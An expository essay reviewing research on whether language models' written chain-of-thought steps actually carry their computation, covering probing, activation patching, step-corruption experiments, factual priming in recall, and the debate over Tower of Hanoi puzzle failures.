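Suppose a model reads "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" It may arrive at 6 while reading the question and then write steps that lead to 6, or it may have no value for A until it has written that B is 5. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) calls the first mode think-to-talk and the second talk-to-think. Both modes could produce the same text. Think-to-talk can still be multi-step reasoning rather than pattern reconstruction, because the model may have computed B in its hidden states before it wrote anything.

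### When each value becomes readable

Kudo and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty, using only single-digit numbers. Three solved examples showed the model how to set out its working. At the hardest level, a problem might be

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, A = ?

and the model would write

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, C = 3, B = 2 + C, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

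The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable at every token position and layer. They tested the probes on sums that did not appear in the training problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B at this level, from the version published in 2026 as *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*:

| Variable | Steps needed | Best accuracy before writing | Best accuracy while writing | First above 90% |
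|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% | in "C = 3" |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% | in "B = 5" |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% | in "A = 6" |

Accuracy began to rise a few tokens before each value appeared in the text, so the probes were not just reading the written digit. The pattern was similar in all nine models the researchers tested on two-step problems. When a problem contained an equation that wasn't needed for the answer, no probe read the value of that equation's variable with more than 44% accuracy.

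The 50.6% for C suggests that the model partly works out simple sums while it reads the question. To find out whether it uses these early results, Kudo and colleagues patched hidden states from one two-step problem into another while keeping the written text fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the hidden states at "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the value of B that the model later wrote, but patching them at the same equation in the working changed it. The final answer also depended strongly on the working and only slightly on the question. Each written value depended mainly on its own equation and on the most recent statement of the information needed to compute it. Some other model families also showed a weak dependence on the question.

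A model that had already computed its answer would have kept that answer despite the patches, so this is good evidence of talk-to-think on these problems. But the solved examples made the model write out every step, which left little need to compute ahead. Kudo and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a probe could predict the answer from the prompt alone when general knowledge was enough, but did poorly on a logic task. Their conclusion may hold only for problems that are hard to solve without writing out the steps.

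For each variable in the written working, the model copies an equation from the question, which is retrieval from the prompt, and then evaluates it, which is rule application. It therefore alternates between the two instead of going through a single fact stage followed by a single rule stage, although it learned this layout from the examples.

### Steps that matter until someone changes them

Adding two three-digit numbers is easy enough that a model might not need its working. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a study from Brown University, used this task to test GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. For 111 + 435, a typical chain was

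111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

Kang and colleagues changed one digit in the model's reasoning chain and checked the next number it produced. If they changed the second "511" to "611", for example, a model that relied on that number would continue with 641. Across five steps and 256 additions, the model gave the result that followed from the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. When it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. They conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had determined its answer independently of the chain.

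This conclusion is too strong, because a model that used its written working carefully could have recovered the original number from it. The "611" came right after "111 + 400 = 511", and changing the final sum left "541 + 5" in place.

The researchers then let the model continue after each change and labelled 60 of the resulting chains by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In the other 23%, it reached the correct answer without acknowledging the error. One altered chain for 252 + 175 began by adding 500, and the model then subtracted 325. Kang and colleagues count this as justifying an answer the model already had, but the model could have found 325 by subtracting 175 from 500, without knowing the total. The clearer cases are the 13% in which the model gave an answer that its working contradicted.

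Two further experiments on the step that adds the tens showed that the outcome depends on how the researchers intervene. Patching a hidden state in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, whereas patching earlier or later layers mostly produced the original. The researchers then recorded the model's attention patterns on ordinary additions and imposed them on the altered chains. The altered result appeared 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the model could adjust its attention. Imposing attention patterns from other altered chains gave 14.7%, so freezing attention was not enough to produce the effect.

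The model therefore probably uses the preceding number in an ordinary run, but relies on it less when it conflicts with the rest of the text. Compensation after ablation can similarly hide a component's role, but here a single wrong digit was enough to cause the change. Combining ordinary attention with altered text is unnatural, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat 39.3% as the share of steps that the model normally uses.

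### Why recovery doesn't show that a step was idle

Reasoning models recover from much larger changes than a wrong digit. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each model's correct chain at one of five points, made a change, and sampled eight continuations. The seven kinds of change included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain. Most models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. The smallest model recovered least well, and early changes were harder to recover from than late ones.

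A model that answers correctly after a written step is altered may still rely on that step when it is left unchanged. If a researcher replaces "B = 5" with "B = 7" in Kudo and colleagues' problem, the model can go back to "B = 2 + 3", calculate 5 again and finish correctly, even though it would have used the original 5 if nobody had changed it. Recovery shows that the model has another way to obtain the result, which may be to repeat the step.

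The length of the continuation gives some evidence that models correct wrong steps placed in their reasoning. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a wrong step made the chain 10% longer than the original, while a correct step written by another model added only 1%. In QwQ-32B, the figures were 16% and 8%. Losing a step that the model did not use should add no length. However, a Wikipedia paragraph added more than 50% in every model, although it contained no calculation to correct, so some of the extra length reflects general disruption.

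The models often wrote "Wait" or another expression of doubt just after the change. Adding "Wait" by hand helped most when an unrelated chain interrupted a logic problem early, raising the share of problems solved by about 20 percentage points. It made much less difference after most other changes.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the chain up to that point, expressions of doubt became less common, most chains became shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. The paraphrases preserved the meaning, so the text must do more than store intermediate results, and its style seems to affect whether the model checks its work.

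von Recum and colleagues also had models continue one another's chains after a change 30% of the way through. The smallest model solved 67.1% of problems when it continued chains from QwQ-32B, hardly more than the 65.3% it solved from its own. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% from the small model's chains. Success therefore depended mostly on the model that did the remaining work, and the stronger model's early steps carried little that the weaker one could use.

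A test can rule out this kind of repair by leaving the model no room to write new steps. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced one type of step with unrelated text from another chain and then asked for a short answer. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, although the same replacement elsewhere in the chain reduced it. The exception was the logic benchmark ProntoQA, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points.

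Even when corrupting a step doesn't change the model's answer, the result is ambiguous if the chain states that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model given a finished chain mainly follows the answer written there. If the chain ends with "the answer is 6", changing "B = 5" may have no effect, even though the model needed that value when it first wrote the 6. Corrupting a finished chain tests how a model reads an answer from it, which may differ from how the model produced the answer.

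### Choosing facts far from the goal

A chain of written steps can carry the computation and still start from poorly chosen facts. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with problems like this one: Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The fact about Judy's mother shares a name with the question but isn't needed to solve the problem.

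The researchers added irrelevant facts to GSM8K problems. PaLM 2 used the irrelevant fact in 57.9% of problems when it shared words with the question and in 18.4% when it did not. For GPT-4, the figures were 35.5% and 21.1%. The models were therefore relying partly on matching words.

To test when models choose irrelevant facts, Aoki and colleagues wrote five-step problems with a distracting, irrelevant fact for each step. They supplied the correct working up to a given step and recorded whether the model next chose the right fact or the irrelevant one. The models chose the irrelevant fact less often as they neared the goal, most clearly in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the models can look only a few steps ahead and rely on word overlap when the goal is too far away.

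The comparison covers only three steps, because the researchers excluded the first and last. Later steps also follow more correct working, which might guide the model whether or not it looks ahead. The four models (the others were Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5) are old, and none is a reasoning model. Kudo et al., von Recum et al. and Kang et al. all used newer models, but none repeated this test, so the result may not apply to current models.

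The finding fits poorly with the idea that those four models begin with a fact-gathering stage, because they were worst at choosing relevant facts early in the chain. It also suggests that one chain can mix a shortcut based on wording with steps that lead to the goal.

### Writing as a way to remember

Written steps also help with questions that seem to need none. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied simple factual questions, such as what year the inventor Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose written reasoning users can switch on or off. Each model has the same stored knowledge in both modes.

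The researchers asked each question up to 100 times and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and sometimes nearly doubled it. The gap often widened as k grew, so reasoning helped the models reach some answers that they almost never produced without it, even over many attempts.

Breaking questions into parts doesn't explain the gain. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, one of the two sets, require a single fact. The questions that involve several steps or need reasoning did not clearly benefit more than the rest, although there are too few of them for a precise comparison.

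One explanation is that extra text lets the model do more computation before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows the accuracy of single attempts.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
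| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Repeating the phrase provided about three-quarters of the gain from reasoning on the first set and seven-eighths on the second. Some of this gain might come from switching to reasoning mode, where the model may perform better. But writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it, so length also mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

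These results are for single attempts. Over many attempts, meaningless text fell well short of real reasoning, so the researchers looked at what the reasoning contained. They extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from reasoning, whereas meaningless text of similar length did not.

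Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and tested the model with different text in its place. Given filler, it named the seventh king. Given the list without the statement about the tenth king, it answered correctly. The researchers call this factual priming, because recalling related facts makes the missing one easier to recall.

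Because of priming, false facts may also do harm. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the chains whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those containing at least one false fact. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 on the two sets, where 1 would mean no effect. The slopes suggest a smaller effect, and random error could account for part of it, because some rates came from as few as 10 chains and errors in the rates on the horizontal axis pull a fitted slope below 1.

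Other work supports the view that reasoning mostly retrieves what a model already stores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has encoded from those it hasn't. It reports that in models designed to reason, written thinking recovered 40% to 65% of encoded facts that the models could not state directly, but only 5% to 15% of facts they had not encoded. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models don't, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that training can improve this reasoning. The text that helps recall need not be a deduction, or even make sense to a reader.

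### Retrieval throughout the chain

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed order in which the model first retrieves facts and then applies rules. Each fact the model writes can change what it recalls next, so retrieval may continue throughout the chain.

They also undermine the measure in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, which counts any accuracy gained from writing out steps as reasoning. By that measure, the 7.3 points Gemini 2.5 Flash gained on SimpleQA-Verified would count as reasoning, although most of the questions ask for one stored fact.

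Written steps can also prime an answer, which differs from both computing it and explaining it after the fact. The name given for the tenth king depended on the list of other kings, so the list was not an after-the-fact explanation. But no rule derives his name from theirs. An answer can therefore depend causally on written steps even when it does not follow logically from them.

### Carrying out a supplied algorithm

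Supplying the rule in the prompt means the model only has to apply it, not find it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely debated paper from Apple. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

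Reasoning models from early 2025 solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. The same happened with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence that the models struggled to follow logical steps as well as to discover them.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were cutting long answers short. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out move by move, which Shojaee and colleagues tested when they supplied the algorithm.

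Output limits are also a poor explanation for failures at 8 disks. By Lawsen's own estimate, 64,000 tokens leave room for the moves of a 12-disk puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues add that with 8 disks the first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that no answer was cut off at its limit of 30,000 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to struggle at around 8 disks.

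Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. This was true of River Crossing with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The unsolvable cases don't affect the test with a supplied algorithm, which used only the other two puzzles.

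Small errors add up over many steps, as in the cipher tasks, so a model's accuracy can collapse on long puzzles even if it can apply the rule. If each move has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is 73% for the 31 moves of a 5-disk puzzle but only 8% for the 255 moves of an 8-disk one. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which suggests about 99.9% accuracy on each move, and at that rate it would still solve 8-disk puzzles 77% of the time. It also made its first error after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy on each move must therefore have varied with the size of the puzzle, even though the rule stayed the same.

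*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) split the Tower of Hanoi into single steps, sampled several answers for each and chose between them by vote. Models could therefore apply the rule reliably enough for a million steps when an outside program tracked the state and filtered out their errors.
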